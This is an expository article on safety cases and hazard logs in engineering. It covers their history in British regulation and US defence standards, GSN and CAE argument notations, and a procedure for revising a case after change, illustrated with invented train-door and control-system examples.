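# Safety cases as tracked artefacts: linking hazards, arguments and evidence through a system's life

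## The parts of a safety case and the links between them

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Engineers write safety cases for railways, warships and offshore platforms, and a regulator or senior manager reads them before letting the system run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for AI, dates the first formal use to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and lists healthcare, high-rise buildings, vehicles with machine-learned software and AI systems as later adopters. The wider term "assurance case" covers arguments about any property of a system, such as security or reliability.

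A safety case describes a system at one moment, but the system then changes. Engineers can manage this by keeping each hazard, claim, test report and open question as a separate record and linking the records, so that when one changes, they can find the others linked to it. This section introduces the terms for hazards first, then those for arguments.

### Hazards and controls

A hazard is a state of the system that could lead to an accident. For example, a train door that can open at speed is a hazard because a passenger could fall out. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), which sets the method for judging the safety of changes to European railways, defines risk as the combination of how often accidents happen and how much harm they do. A control, which the regulation calls a "safety measure", makes the hazard rarer or its consequences milder.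 When engineers choose a control, they write down what it has to achieve as a safety requirement.

Residual risk is the risk that remains with all the controls in place. It never reaches zero, so the definition of a safety case includes the word "acceptably". In British practice, the test is whether the risk is as low as reasonably practicable. The railway regulation, as the Commission amended it in 2015, sets numerical targets for some electronic functions. If a failure could lead directly to an accident that kills one person or a few, engineers need not reduce the risk further once they have shown that the function fails no more than 10⁻⁷ times per operating hour. For an accident with many deaths, the figure is 10⁻⁹. In a fleet of 100 trains, each running 5,000 hours a year, one failure would be expected every 20 years at the first rate and every 2,000 years at the second. The engineers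 must also control systematic faults, meaning errors in the specification, design or maintenance, because a design error can make a function fail even when all its components work.

Several standard techniques help engineers find hazards and their causes:

- Fault tree analysis starts from an unwanted event and works back to the combinations of failures that could produce it.
- Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) runs the other way, from each way a part can fail to the effects on the whole system.
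- In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through a design flow by flow, applying guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" and asking what each deviation would do.
- System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) models the system as controllers issuing commands and looks for commands that would be unsafe in some circumstances, even with every part working.

Different hazard analysis techniques find different problems. Gleirscher and Carlan (2017), in *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases*, applied fault tree analysis and FMEA to a simplified train door controller. One path in their fault tree for "train departs with open doors" combined a broken optical encoder with faulty infrared sensors, and this finding led to more robust sensors. Their FMEA identified a controller that calculates the wrong door position, which led to the same sensors plus a fault detector inside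 the controller. Each finding needs its own record so that the reason for the design change isn't lost.

### Claims, evidence and the report

A claim is a statement that can be true or false and needs support. Evidence is a test result, analysis, proof or field record offered to support a claim. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, usually through several layers of smaller claims. An assumption is a statement the argument relies on without proving. Context specifies the system version, the environment and the meanings of words for which a claim holds. Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, illustrates the role of context by asking the reader to argue that an ordinary house brick is safe.

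Argument and evidence depend on each other, but in practice the argument is often missing. Kelly, who has reviewed safety cases and talked to other practitioners, describes documents with hundreds of pages of fault trees and FMEA tables but almost no explanation of how they relate to the safety objectives. This is one expert's experience, not a survey, but it explains why later standards specify the structure in such detail. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), the international standard on the structure of assurance cases, gives each item of evidence four fields: the document or data itself, the scope over which it applies, its uncertainty, and its assumptions. A test report filed without its scope, uncertainty and assumptions can look stronger than it is.

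People also use "safety case" for two different things. The UK Ministry of Defence separates them in *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), a procedure for equipment projects in ASEMS, its online safety manual. The safety case is the whole argument with its body of evidence. The safety case report is a dated document that summarises the case at a milestone, such as the start of trials or entry into service, and records progress since the last one. Under this procedure, nobody can approve the body of evidence itself. Managers and regulators approve the report, which describes the case at one date, and the case continues to change afterwards.

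Authors differ slightly on what the safety case includes. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025), a paper on automated vehicles, defines it as the argument plus the documents the argument refers to. The ISO/IEC/IEEE standard requires the report to include a complete index, from which a reader could assemble the full case. Kelly warns that an organisation can have a document with "Safety Case" on the cover but no convincing argument that its system is safe, and this warning applies under any of these definitions.

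### An illustrative example: train doors

The following example is illustrative. Its records and numbers are invented, though the system resembles the door controller that Gleirscher and Carlan analysed.

Engineers working on a new train create a hazard record, H-01, for the possibility that a passenger door could open while the train is moving. They derive a safety requirement, SR-01, from H-01: the doors shall stay locked while the train is moving. The control is an interlock, a circuit that blocks any command to release the doors unless a speed sensor on the axle indicates that the train has stopped. The engineers then make a claim, C-01, that the interlock keeps the doors locked while the train is moving.

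The evidence is the interlock test report, T-01, now in its third version. In the tests for version 1, the doors released twice at low speed. The engineers corrected the software and repeated the tests on a test bench for version 2. For version 3 they ran the corrected software, release 2.1, on a real train and sent 400 release commands at speeds from 3 to 160 km/h. The doors stayed locked every time.

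All of this depends on a working speed sensor, and sensors wear, so the engineers record the assumption that maintenance staff check the sensor every six months (A-01). Under hard braking on a wet rail, the wheels can lock and slide, and the engineers do not yet know whether the sensor would then report a standstill while the train was still moving. They record this as an open question (Q-01).

As a row in a table, the chain looks like this:

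| Hazard record | Safety requirement | Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-01: a door could open while the train is moving | SR-01: doors shall stay locked while the train is moving | C-01: the interlock keeps the doors locked while the train is moving | T-01, version 3: interlock test report, software 2.1 | A-01: staff check the speed sensor every six months | Q-01: do sliding wheels look like a standstill? |

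The same records also form an argument:

- **H-01 is under control**, because the train meets SR-01.
  - The train meets SR-01, because C-01 is true.
    - Context: this class of train with interlock software 2.1, where "moving" means 3 km/h or faster.
    - Evidence: T-01, version 3, in which the doors stayed locked through 400 release commands across the speed range.
    - Assumption: A-01, since a worn sensor could report a standstill at speed.
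    - Doubt: Q-01, which nobody has resolved.

The table is easier to search and sort, but the argument also gives reasons, and a reviewer can challenge each one. For example, a reviewer could ask whether SR-01 is enough to control H-01, or whether a broken latch could let a door open despite the interlock. The reviewer could also question the test evidence. If the trials were representative, 400 successful commands in a row show with 95% confidence only that the interlock fails on fewer than about 1 command in 130. That is respectable support for the interlock's logic but far too little to support a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, which would need other evidence, such as a fault tree with measured component failure rates. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language for safety arguments, represents such a chain with boxes and arrows. The Safety-Critical Systems Club, which maintains the notation,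 warns in its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) that drawing an argument does not make it true.

Another complication with A-01 is that the company that builds the train will probably not maintain it. The railway regulation requires a project to document any assumption about maintenance made during design or risk assessment. A company that cannot control a hazard alone has to pass the matter to another, and may count the hazard as controlled only when the second company has evaluated the risk and everyone concerned has agreed on the solution. The builder therefore cannot count the hazard as controlled just by writing "staff check the sensor" in its own table.

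### Versions, links and baselines

Each of the six records in the example is an artefact, meaning an item of safety work with an identifier and a version. The identifier picks out one item, and the version shows which state of it is meant. "The interlock test report" is ambiguous without a version number, because version 1 reports that the doors opened and version 3 reports that they stayed shut.

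A trace link is a recorded relation between two artefacts, such as "T-01, version 3, supports C-01". *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), a paper on generating linked system models with AI, describes traceability as the ability to relate any identifiable artefact to any other, maintain the links over time, and use the resulting network to answer questions. Most of the labour goes into maintaining the links. Links can also start earlier than the hazard record. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), each claim draws on an element of the hazard analysis, so when analysts revise the analysis, they can find the claims that also need revision.

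A baseline is a frozen set of artefact versions on which someone based a decision to release or operate the system. For the train, it would list the current version of every record in the table, along with interlock software 2.1. The engineers can keep editing their working copies without changing the baseline.

With identifiers, versions, links and baselines in place, an engineer should be able to answer four questions without relying on anyone's memory:

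- Which hazards lack evidence? The engineer follows the links forward from every hazard record. H-01 leads to a test report. Suppose there is also an H-02, that the doors stay locked in an emergency after the train has stopped, with a requirement but no test. The chain breaks off, and the gap is visible.
- Which claims rest on this test? Here the engineer goes backwards. If the speed readings in T-01 turn out to be wrong, the links lead to C-01 and from there to H-01.
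- What did people believe at release? The baseline holds the versions that the approvers had in front of them, including the assumptions, whatever anyone has learned since.
- What is still open? Q-01 has no answer, and its link to C-01 shows what depends on it.

An open question need not stop a release. The Ministry of Defence lets a project pass a milestone with incomplete safety information, subject to what it calls caveats. For the train, a caveat might require the guard to check by eye that the train has stopped before releasing the doors. ASEMS lists what the person in charge should consider: how to tell the people affected about the caveat, how to enforce it, whether it brings new hazards, and whether several caveats together could make things worse. If the caveat has its own record with a link to Q-01, the engineers can find it and lift it when they have the answer. Otherwise it may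 stay in force after the reason for it has gone.

These answers are only as reliable as the recorded links. If nobody recorded that the emergency release shares a circuit with the interlock, a search for everything the interlock affects will miss H-02, but the result will still look complete.

### Why a finished case goes out of date

Suppose the train enters service with every record in order. The most obvious threat is a design change. The supplier issues interlock software 2.2, and T-01 becomes a report about software the train no longer runs. T-01 may still be good evidence if the change affected only the fault display, but someone has to establish that. Change impact analysis is the process of working out which artefacts a change may have made invalid, and the main functional-safety standards for industrial electronics and for road vehicles require it.

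A change of use or environment can undermine the case even if no component changes. If an operator moves the trains from a dry inland route to a wooded line where wet leaves coat the rails each autumn, Q-01, which mattered little before, becomes urgent. Rules also change. The Commission set the design targets of 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ in their present form when it amended the regulation two years after issuing it.

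New knowledge can also cast doubt on a safety case. When another operator reports that its doors released during a wheel slide, C-01 is in doubt even though the train has not changed. The Ministry of Defence wants its projects to look for such counter-evidence throughout a system's life by trying to refute their own safety cases. If they find any, they should question the validity of the whole case and, if the case is damaged seriously enough, take the system out of service.

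The ministry's examples of changes that should prompt a revision include repairs, new roles, accident reports, inspection findings and use beyond the original design life. They also include contracting out safety management functions, which is easy to overlook. Suppose the train operator hands maintenance to an outside firm whose standard contract specifies an annual sensor check. A-01 is now false, although nobody has changed the train, the software or the route. With a link from A-01 to C-01, an engineer could trace the effect of the new contract to the door hazard, provided that somebody thought to look up the assumption when signing the contract.

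Often no such link exists. *ACCESS* (2024), a paper on building safety-critical systems around their assurance cases, cites research in which practitioners managed the completeness of evidence and the effects of change mostly by hand, sometimes with no traceability information.

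## Hazard logs and the first safety case laws, to the mid-1990s

Safety arguments and hazard tracking began as separate practices, which is one reason the links between them are so often missing. British regulators developed the duty to argue that a system is safe over about thirty years, mostly in response to accidents. The American military developed hazard tracking to manage the contractors who built its missiles and aircraft.

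### The duty to argue for safety

A fire at the Windscale plutonium works in 1957 led to Britain's first Nuclear Installations Act and a nuclear inspectorate (Nuclear Engineering International). Under a 1965 Act, a nuclear plant needs a licence to operate. One of the standard licence conditions requires the operator to produce and maintain an adequate safety case, according to *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002), a history by an Australian offshore safety official.

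The chemical industry came next. In 1974 several tonnes of cyclohexane escaped from a plant at Flixborough after a badly executed modification, and the explosion killed 28 workers. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, set up a panel of experts, which proposed in 1976 that operators identify their major hazards, control them and prepare to limit the damage. In the same year a plant at Seveso in Italy released dioxin. The European directive that followed drew on the British ideas, and Britain put it into law in 1984 as the Control of Industrial Major Accident Hazards Regulations (CIMAH). Manufacturers had to write a safety report on their dangerous substances, their management system, possible major accidents and the measures against them. Wilkinson calls this radical for its time because it made companies assess their own sites.

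CIMAH did not apply offshore. On 6 July 1988 an explosion on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, started a series of fires that destroyed the platform and killed 167 men. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, published his report in November 1990, and the energy secretary summarised it in Parliament (Hansard, 1990). Cullen found that failures of communication and weak management control lay behind the explosion, and that senior managers at Occidental, the operator, had been too easily satisfied that the platform was safe. Government inspectors had visited regularly and found deficiencies, some of which led to prosecutions, but they had not sufficiently examined how the company managed safety.

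Cullen made 106 recommendations. He chiefly recommended that operators carry out a formal safety assessment of each installation and present it to the regulator as a safety case. The case would cover the company's management system, the control of major hazards, and plans for a temporary refuge and a way off the platform. A new installation could not start work until the regulator had accepted its case.

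*The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* put this into law from 31 May 1993, with separate lists of required contents for the design, operation and abandonment of a fixed platform. Operators of existing installations had until 30 November 1995 to get a case accepted. Barrell, who ran HSE's offshore division, explains in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (1992) that an onshore CIMAH report only had to give certain information, whereas an offshore case had to demonstrate that the arrangements were adequate and the risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). An operator could decline a measure if it could show that the cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk. Barrell replied to critics of formal acceptance that it would be inconsistent to demand a demonstration and then not judge it.

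According to Wilkinson, once the regulator has accepted a safety case, it is an offence to run the installation in any way other than the case describes. Acceptance was still a judgement about a document. HSE, the regulator, warns in *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, its guide to the successor regulations, that acceptance "does not mean that the installation is safe".

HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) estimated the industry's costs to the end of 1995 at £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion and reported a substantial reduction in risk. The risk figures came from calculations in a limited number of safety cases, so they are weaker evidence than a fall in accidents would be. Independent researchers also interviewed managers at 21 companies. Most supported the idea behind the regulations, but many found the process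 bureaucratic, and one complained of having to write separate cases for installations of identical design. Nine companies said the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems, while most of the others gave more credit to Cullen's report.

In 1994, regulations extended safety cases to the railways. HSE had to reorganise, as it had for the offshore industry, to assess many cases within fixed time limits.

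### Hazard tracking in American defence contracts

American system safety standards began with ballistic missiles. McAllister and Turner's *Evolution of MIL-STD-882E* traces them to a 1962 Air Force document, before which engineers did safety analyses after the fact. In July 1969 the Department of Defense issued MIL-STD-882, which required a system safety programme for the products and systems the department bought.

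The first revision, the Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1977), required contractors to grade hazards by severity, from catastrophic to negligible, and gave an example scale of probability, from frequent to impossible. It also set an order of preference for dealing with hazards: design them out, add safety devices, add warnings, and rely on procedures and training only where nothing else would work. Hazard analyses had to include "closed-loop" procedures to ensure that each finding was resolved in a timely way. Without these, an analyst could report a hazard and never learn whether anyone had acted on it.

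The Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1993), known as MIL-STD-882C, treated hazard tracking as a separate contract task. The contractor kept a hazard log that recorded, among other things, who had to act on each hazard and which controls they recommended. An entry was closed when the "managing activity", usually the government office buying the system, signed to accept the risk. A companion task called for regular progress reports listing the status of each hazard and every recommended action not yet carried out. However, buyers chose the tasks for each contract and could leave out both of these.

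A signature shows who accepted a risk, but not whether the controls work. According to slides from NDIA, an American defence industry association, the 2012 revision requires a hazard tracking system to record the verification of risk reductions and the acceptance of the remaining risk as separate items.

The British and American practices had different strengths. A regulator could see from an offshore safety case how the hardware, the management system and the escape routes were supposed to work together to keep people alive. A hazard log could not show this. Even if every item in a log is closed, some hazards may be missing from it, or many small risks, each acceptable alone, may add up to an unacceptable one.

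Hazards were easier to follow up in the log than in a safety case written for submission. An engineer could look up a hazard in the log and find who was responsible for acting on it and whether the customer had accepted the remaining risk. The 1992 regulations allowed an operator's safety case to rely on measures that "will be" taken, and someone reading it two years later could not tell from it whether anyone had taken them.

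### Inside a hazard log

British defence projects use a hazard log that contains more than the American one. The UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log* (2022), a procedure in the same online manual as its safety case guidance, treats the log as the main source of the arguments for putting a system into service. The current text is much later than the period covered here, but it describes in detail how such a log works.

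Before anyone enters a hazard in the log, the project chooses paper or software, agrees on risk categories and what each status means, and appoints an administrator. Only the administrator can add, edit or close hazards, and everyone else has read-only access. The project also has to settle the log's structure early, because each change leaves an audit trail, which makes the log trustworthy but makes badly defined entries hard to reorganise later.

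The suggested log has five parts:

1. The introduction describes the system, its scope of use, its safety requirements and the scales for severity and probability.
2. The accident data list each possible accident, with the hazards that could cause it.
3. The hazard data contain a record for each hazard and a summary of where they all stand.
4. The statement of risk classification gives the current risk class of the whole system.
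5. The journal is a history of the log itself, with references to the analyses and committee minutes behind the entries.

When someone identifies a hazard, the team works out the accident sequences, the chains of events that could lead from it to harm. The team evaluates the risk of each sequence, agrees on controls and then checks whether the new hazard is connected to any already in the log.

The train doors from the previous section can illustrate the result. If the builder kept its log in this way, the record for H-01 might look like this, again with invented entries:

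| Field | Entry for H-01 |
|---|---|
| Reference and description | H-01: a passenger door could open while the train is moving. See door control drawings, issue 4 |
| Severity and probability targets | Could kill a passenger. Random failures: at most 10⁻⁷ per operating hour. Systematic faults: follow the design rules for the interlock's integrity level |
| Predicted probability of random failures | 4 × 10⁻⁸ per operating hour, from a fault tree |
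| Further action needed? | Yes: sliding wheels might look like a standstill (Q-01) |
| Possible ways to reduce the risk | Add a speed sensor on an axle without brakes, then re-evaluate the accident sequence |
| Action taken, or reason for taking none | Interlock installed with software 2.1. Wheel-slide test planned |
| Full analysis | Hazard analysis report, section 3 |

The record still requires action even though the predicted probability is well within the target, because the prediction covers only random failures. A speed sensor that gives a false reading when the wheels slide would be a systematic fault.

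A log must also link these records, because hazards, accidents and controls have many-to-many relationships. The same accident, a passenger falling from the train, could result from a door opening at speed or from the doors opening on the side without a platform. A control can also make one hazard less likely and another more likely. The interlock makes H-01 less likely, but if its speed sensor sticks, the doors may stay locked after an emergency stop, which is H-02. An engineer who looked only at H-01 would miss this. The UK Ministry of Defence therefore wants log reports to show the links among hazards, accidents and controls, and to distinguish controls already in place from those still being planned or considered.

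These links also affect who is responsible for what. A hazard usually has several controls of different kinds, so the ministry gives each control an owner, and only whoever holds overall authority for safety on the project is responsible for mitigating the hazard as a whole. The main contractor might own a design change, the training authority a topic in a maintenance course, and the user an operating procedure. On the train, the interlock would belong to its supplier and the six-monthly sensor check to the maintenance company. If a hazard turns out to be another project's responsibility, the team passes the information on and records that it has done so.

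The administrator should update the log whenever one of these things happens:

- Someone identifies a new hazard or possible accident, through analysis or because the design, a procedure or the operating environment has changed.
- A relevant incident occurs, including one during a test or demonstration.
- New information comes to light about a hazard, incident or accident already in the log.
- Someone creates or reissues a safety document.

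For the train, a new third version of the interlock test report would trigger an update to the log, and so would news that another operator's doors had released during a wheel slide. The main contractor may run the log during development and hand it over to the ministry's own team once the equipment is in service.

### Closing an entry

The UK Ministry of Defence regards it as best practice to keep a hazard "open", and its ALARP argument provisional, until someone has confirmed that all the mitigation actions are satisfactorily complete. A designer may decide early on that an operating procedure will control a hazard, but the procedure may not be written until years later. If the entry were closed when the decision was made, the log would show a control that did not yet exist. Before closing H-01, the builder would need the result of the wheel-slide test and confirmation that the maintenance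 company had taken on the sensor checks.

Equipment should not enter service, or even go to trials where it could present a hazard, before someone has formally declared its risks ALARP. The guidance allows a military project, exceptionally, to make this declaration with mitigation measures outstanding if it has followed "strict guidelines", which SMP11 does not list. This is useful when forces need equipment urgently, but it weakens the declaration, because a reader who sees "ALARP" has to check whether the controls are in place or only promised. Somebody also has to go back and finish the work. The hazard log of the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft, discussed in a later section, is the best-known example of a log with entries that stayed open in service.

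Nobody should delete an entry. If a hazard no longer matters, the administrator closes it, marks it "out of scope" or "not considered credible", and records the justification. One reason is that the log may come up in court. Another is that the justification can stop being true. Suppose the train builder closed a hazard about ice jamming the doors because the trains would run only where it never freezes. If an operator later moves them to a colder line, an engineer can find the old entry, see that the reason for closing it no longer holds, and reopen it. If the builder had deleted the entry, the operator's engineers would have to identify the hazard again.

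### Safety cases that only pointed at the log

A safety case needs to do more than refer to the hazard log, even a well-kept one. The log contains reasons for individual decisions, but its hazard record has no field for the claim in the safety case that each decision supports. The full analysis is in another report, which the record cites. The ministry also cautions that recording how hazards and accidents relate to safety requirements could overload a poorly structured log.

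By the mid-1990s, Wilson, Kelly and McDermid at the University of York had experience with safety cases in the aerospace, car, nuclear power and railway industries. *Safety Case Development* draws on that experience and describes a typical safety case as a single linear document that summarised and linked the results in many other documents. Engineers usually did several kinds of analysis, each feeding results into the next, but the main connection between them was the hazard log, which linked them only coarsely. The researchers found surprising inconsistencies between analyses in real safety cases, and calculations often came without their formulas or assumptions. They invariably had to add their own notes and cross-references to follow the reasoning, though they often found a convincing argument in the end.

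Their example of an experimental computer-aided braking system shows how much reasoning can be lost between an analysis and a log entry. The system calculates brake pressure with two sophisticated programs and a basic one as a fallback. A hazard and operability study of 66 possible deviations led to a log of seven hazards. For one of them, braking out of proportion to what the driver asks for, the engineers drew a fault tree and found six minimal combinations of events that could cause it. In four of these, both sophisticated programs fail to deliver a value and something also goes wrong with the basic one. The other two are single events, in which one of the sophisticated programs delivers a wrong value that gets through.

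One of the system's design goals was that no single failure should lead to a hazard, so the engineers had to address those two events. They required both sophisticated programs to "fail silent", meaning that a faulty program should deliver nothing instead of a wrong value, and they required the basic program to be especially reliable. An entry that read "closed, see fault tree" would be accurate, but a reviewer would have to work out why the design needed silent failures. A later engineer could remove that feature without realising that the safety goal depended on it.

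In Wilson and colleagues' experience, skilled engineers usually produced sound safety cases, relying on a few people who knew the system well to keep them coherent. They expected flaws to arise later, during maintenance. Without a record of the reasoning, engineers could not tell which parts of a case a change had affected, and they tended to redo more of it than necessary. The group proposed a remedy that included a diagram of the argument, an early form of Goal Structuring Notation.

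## Diagrams of the argument and a procedure for changing it, 1994 to 2004

Drawing the argument as a diagram was one way to keep the reasoning that hazard logs and long reports lost. *The Goal Structuring Notation*, a case study the University of York submitted to the Research Excellence Framework (REF), Britain's assessment of university research, lists a 1994 paper by McDermid on the Safety Argument Manager (SAM), a computer tool for safety arguments. Kelly then developed the Goal Structuring Notation in a doctoral thesis at York.

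Kelly gives an example of the prose that made diagrams attractive, taken from a real safety case with the system's identity removed. The passage, about warnings, carries over assumptions from one document, refers to a numbered hazard in another, and adds that operating limits "will need to be introduced" while engineers collect more data. Readers can't easily tell what it claims or whether anyone has set the limits. Kelly's main objection to such text is that the people working on a safety case may understand its argument differently.

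By 2003 the notation's users included the teams behind the Eurofighter's avionics, the Jubilee line extension in London and Rolls-Royce's Trent engine controls. Kelly reports that companies using it understood their arguments better and agreed on them faster, but gives no measurements.

### The elements of a GSN diagram

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) has six main elements, each with its own shape:

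| Element | Shape | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | The control system is safe |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | The way the argument divides a goal into smaller goals | Argue over each software hazard in turn |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to evidence | A fault tree |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | A definition, scope or source that a goal relies on | The list of hazards from a hazard analysis |
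| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | A statement the argument uses without supporting it | The instruction times in a timing analysis are correct |
| Justification | Oval marked "J" | The reason for a goal or strategy | 10⁻⁶ a year is the limit for catastrophic hazards |

Two kinds of arrow connect the elements of a diagram. An arrow with a solid head, now called SupportedBy and originally SolvedBy, runs from a goal to the smaller goals, strategies or solutions that support it. An arrow with a hollow head, InContextOf, runs from a goal or strategy to its context, assumptions and justifications. According to the Safety-Critical Systems Club's note on the notation's data model, an arrow from A to B means that B supports A. The arrows therefore point down the page towards the evidence, and an engineer who doubts a piece of evidence has to follow them backwards to find the claims that depend on it.

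Under the Ministry of Defence's *Goal structuring notation and claim trees*, authors should write each goal, assumption and justification as a single statement with a subject and a verb, so that it is either true or false. For example, they could write "The interlock keeps the doors locked while the train is moving", but not "Interlock testing", because nobody can agree or disagree with it.

An explicit assumption can also mark something that another party has to settle, according to Adelard, a London safety consultancy that makes software for drawing these diagrams. On the train, A-01 is one such assumption, because the maintenance company has to check the speed sensor.

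### An argument for a control system

Kelly and McDermid's main example is an argument for a computer-based control system. It appears in Kelly and McDermid's *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, which also contains their procedure for handling change. Written as an outline, the diagram looks like this (its hazards H1 to H3 have nothing to do with the train's H-01 and H-02):

- **Goal: the control system is safe.**
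  - **Goal: all identified hazards have gone or are sufficiently rare or mild.**
    - Context: the list of hazards from a functional hazard analysis, and the risk targets that define "sufficiently".
    - Goal: H1 cannot occur. Solution: formal verification, a mathematical proof about the design.
    - Goal: the probability of H2 is below 10⁻⁶ a year. Justification: this is the limit for catastrophic hazards. Solution: fault tree analysis.
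    - Goal: the probability of H3 is below 10⁻³ a year. Solution: fault tree analysis.
  - **Goal: the software's integrity level suits the hazards.**
    - Context: the same list of hazards, and a safety standard's guidelines on integrity levels.
    - Goal: the primary protection system meets level 4. Solution: evidence about how engineers developed it.
    - Goal: the secondary protection system meets level 2. Solution: the same kind of evidence.

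An integrity level is a grade of rigour in development, and level 4 is the strictest. The second branch deals with systematic faults in the software, which the fault trees mostly leave out. It is the weaker branch because evidence that a team used good tools and audited its work gives little direct information about what the finished software does. Both Kelly and ASEMS rank arguments from the development process below arguments from the product.

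The diagram makes some weak points easy to find. Both branches depend on the same list of hazards, so if the hazard analysis missed one, the whole argument is in doubt. The word "identified" in the first branch is accurate, but it means the claim could be true of a dangerous system. The diagram also gives a reason for the limit on H2 but not for the limit on H3, which is a thousand times looser. A reviewer would have to look for that reason in the risk targets.

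### Claims-Argument-Evidence

The main alternative to GSN is Claims-Argument-Evidence (CAE), which Bishop and Bloomfield developed at Adelard. Their early accounts of it include *The SHIP Safety Case Approach* and *A Methodology for Safety Case Development* (1998). CAE draws on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who distinguished the facts behind a claim from the "warrant", the general way of reasoning from those facts to the claim.

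CAE has three main kinds of element, compared with six in GSN. Authors write context, assumptions and justifications into the argument because CAE has no separate shapes for them. For the train, the claim would be that the interlock keeps the doors locked, and the evidence would be the test report. The argument would explain why 400 commands on a real train are a fair test of the interlock, and state that the result holds only for software 2.1 with a working speed sensor. In GSN, the software version would be a context element and the working sensor an assumption, each with its own identifier. CAE diagrams are simpler to read, but an engineer looking for everything that depends on software 2.1 may have to search the text of the arguments.

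In CAE, "argument" can mean either the whole set of smaller claims between a main claim and its evidence, or the reason why one particular step is valid. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear safety regulator, explained both meanings in *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), a guide for its inspectors. If two teams use the word differently, both could believe they have recorded the argument when only one has explained its reasoning.

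ONR also listed five standard ways to develop a claim: make it more precise, replace it with an equivalent claim, divide it into parts, calculate it from other values, or support it directly with evidence. One of its sample claims is that a reactor is safe to restart with its graphite "in its current condition". The next layer of claims would have to define that condition, for instance by the number and size of the cracks.

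The guide warned that companies that adopted CAE by first buying a tool had made little progress. Their staff filled in diagrams without asking what they were trying to show or whether the evidence was enough.

### The safety case as a configuration

Engineers already used configuration management to track the parts of a complex product by their identifiers, versions and links. Kelly and McDermid applied it to the safety case. Each goal, strategy, solution, context, assumption and justification in a GSN diagram becomes a configuration item, and each arrow becomes a configuration relationship. The configuration is the full set of items and relationships at a given time.

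Engineers can maintain a diagram of an argument as a record, as well as use it to explain the argument. A baseline can list the version of every goal and assumption along with the version of every hardware part.

Existing rules required revisions to safety cases but included little advice on how to make them. Britain's 1994 railway regulations, for example, required operators to revise a safety case "whenever it is appropriate". Kelly and McDermid, whose work Rolls-Royce funded, identified four problems from the literature and from discussions with the company's safety engineers. Engineers overlooked changes that seemed harmless, struggled to trace indirect effects, did not justify how much of the case they had revised, and often had no record of the assumptions behind a claim.

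The procedure has a damage phase, in which engineers find out what a change has undermined, and a recovery phase, in which they repair it. The text mentions six steps, but the diagram and headings show five.

### The damage phase

In step 1, someone recognises a challenge to the safety case. An argument connects the safety requirements, the evidence and the context, all of which come from outside it. A challenge to any of these can undermine the argument even if its logic is sound. Regulators may add a requirement after an accident, as they did when a thrust reverser deployed in flight on a Lauda Air airliner. Operators may want to run a plant past its planned life, as British operators did with the Magnox nuclear reactors.

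Changes in behaviour are harder to notice. Kelly and McDermid describe a warning buzzer in a train cab that sounds more often than necessary, so drivers may learn to cancel it without thinking. The equipment still works as designed, but the safety case depends on the assumption that drivers will respond to the warning. To catch such changes, the operator needs routine monitoring and a system for reporting failures and incidents.

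In step 2, the engineer expresses the challenge in the diagram's terms and puts a cross over the affected element. If the failure rates in a fault tree are wrong, the cross goes on the solution that refers to the tree. If an aircraft flies outside its operating limits, the cross goes on the context element that defines those limits. A change in requirements may also be a challenge to context. For example, an argument may address a regulator's safety principles one by one, with the published principles as its context. When the regulator revises them, the list of goals underneath may no longer be complete.

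Step 3 is to follow the arrows. A challenge to a goal, strategy or solution calls into question its support for the goals above it, its relationship to the elements below it, and its fit with its context. A challenge to context spreads further, because goals lower in the diagram inherit the context of the goals above them. If the definition of "moving" for the train changed from 3 km/h to 1 km/h, every goal beneath that context element would need checking, as would the tests, which started at 3 km/h.

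These rules identify possible damage and are deliberately pessimistic. If an engineer applied them without judgement, a challenge could spread up to a parent goal and down its other branches until it covered most of the diagram. At each arrow, the engineer has to decide whether the change affects the next element. Kelly and McDermid suggest recording the reasons when it does not, because otherwise a later reader cannot tell whether anyone checked that element.

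### The recovery phase

In step 4, the engineer chooses a repair. Kelly and McDermid suggest asking whether the argument would hold with a weaker requirement, a narrower context or additional evidence. If none of these is acceptable, the system itself may have to change. Cost and availability also affect the choice.

Repairing one branch of the argument can damage another, for example when a design change invalidates a test that the other branch relies on. The engineer therefore treats each repair as a new challenge and returns to step 2, so a single change may need several rounds.

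In step 5, the engineer restores the argument, starting at the highest damaged goal and working down, even though damage spreads upwards from the evidence. At each level the engineer decides whether the goal can stand as written or needs new wording, until the argument again reaches evidence that supports it. Starting at the top keeps attention on what the system has to achieve, whereas an engineer who started with the new evidence might be tempted to adjust each claim to fit it.

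### When field data contradict a failure rate

One of Kelly and McDermid's examples is a chain of five elements. The top goal is that the system is acceptably safe. Below it is a goal that the probability of failure is less than 10⁻³ a year, supported by a fault tree estimate of 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. That estimate relies on a claim that the components are as reliable as the fault tree assumes, and the evidence for this claim is an FMEA of the components. Operating experience then contradicts the FMEA.

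They do not say what is in the fault tree, so the details below are invented to match their estimate. Suppose the system fails if both of its two sensors fail in the same year or if a shared valve sticks. The FMEA gives each sensor a 1% chance of failing in a year, and the valve a chance of 3 × 10⁻⁵. If the sensors fail independently, the probability of system failure is:

0.01 × 0.01 + 0.00003 = 0.00013, or 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ a year

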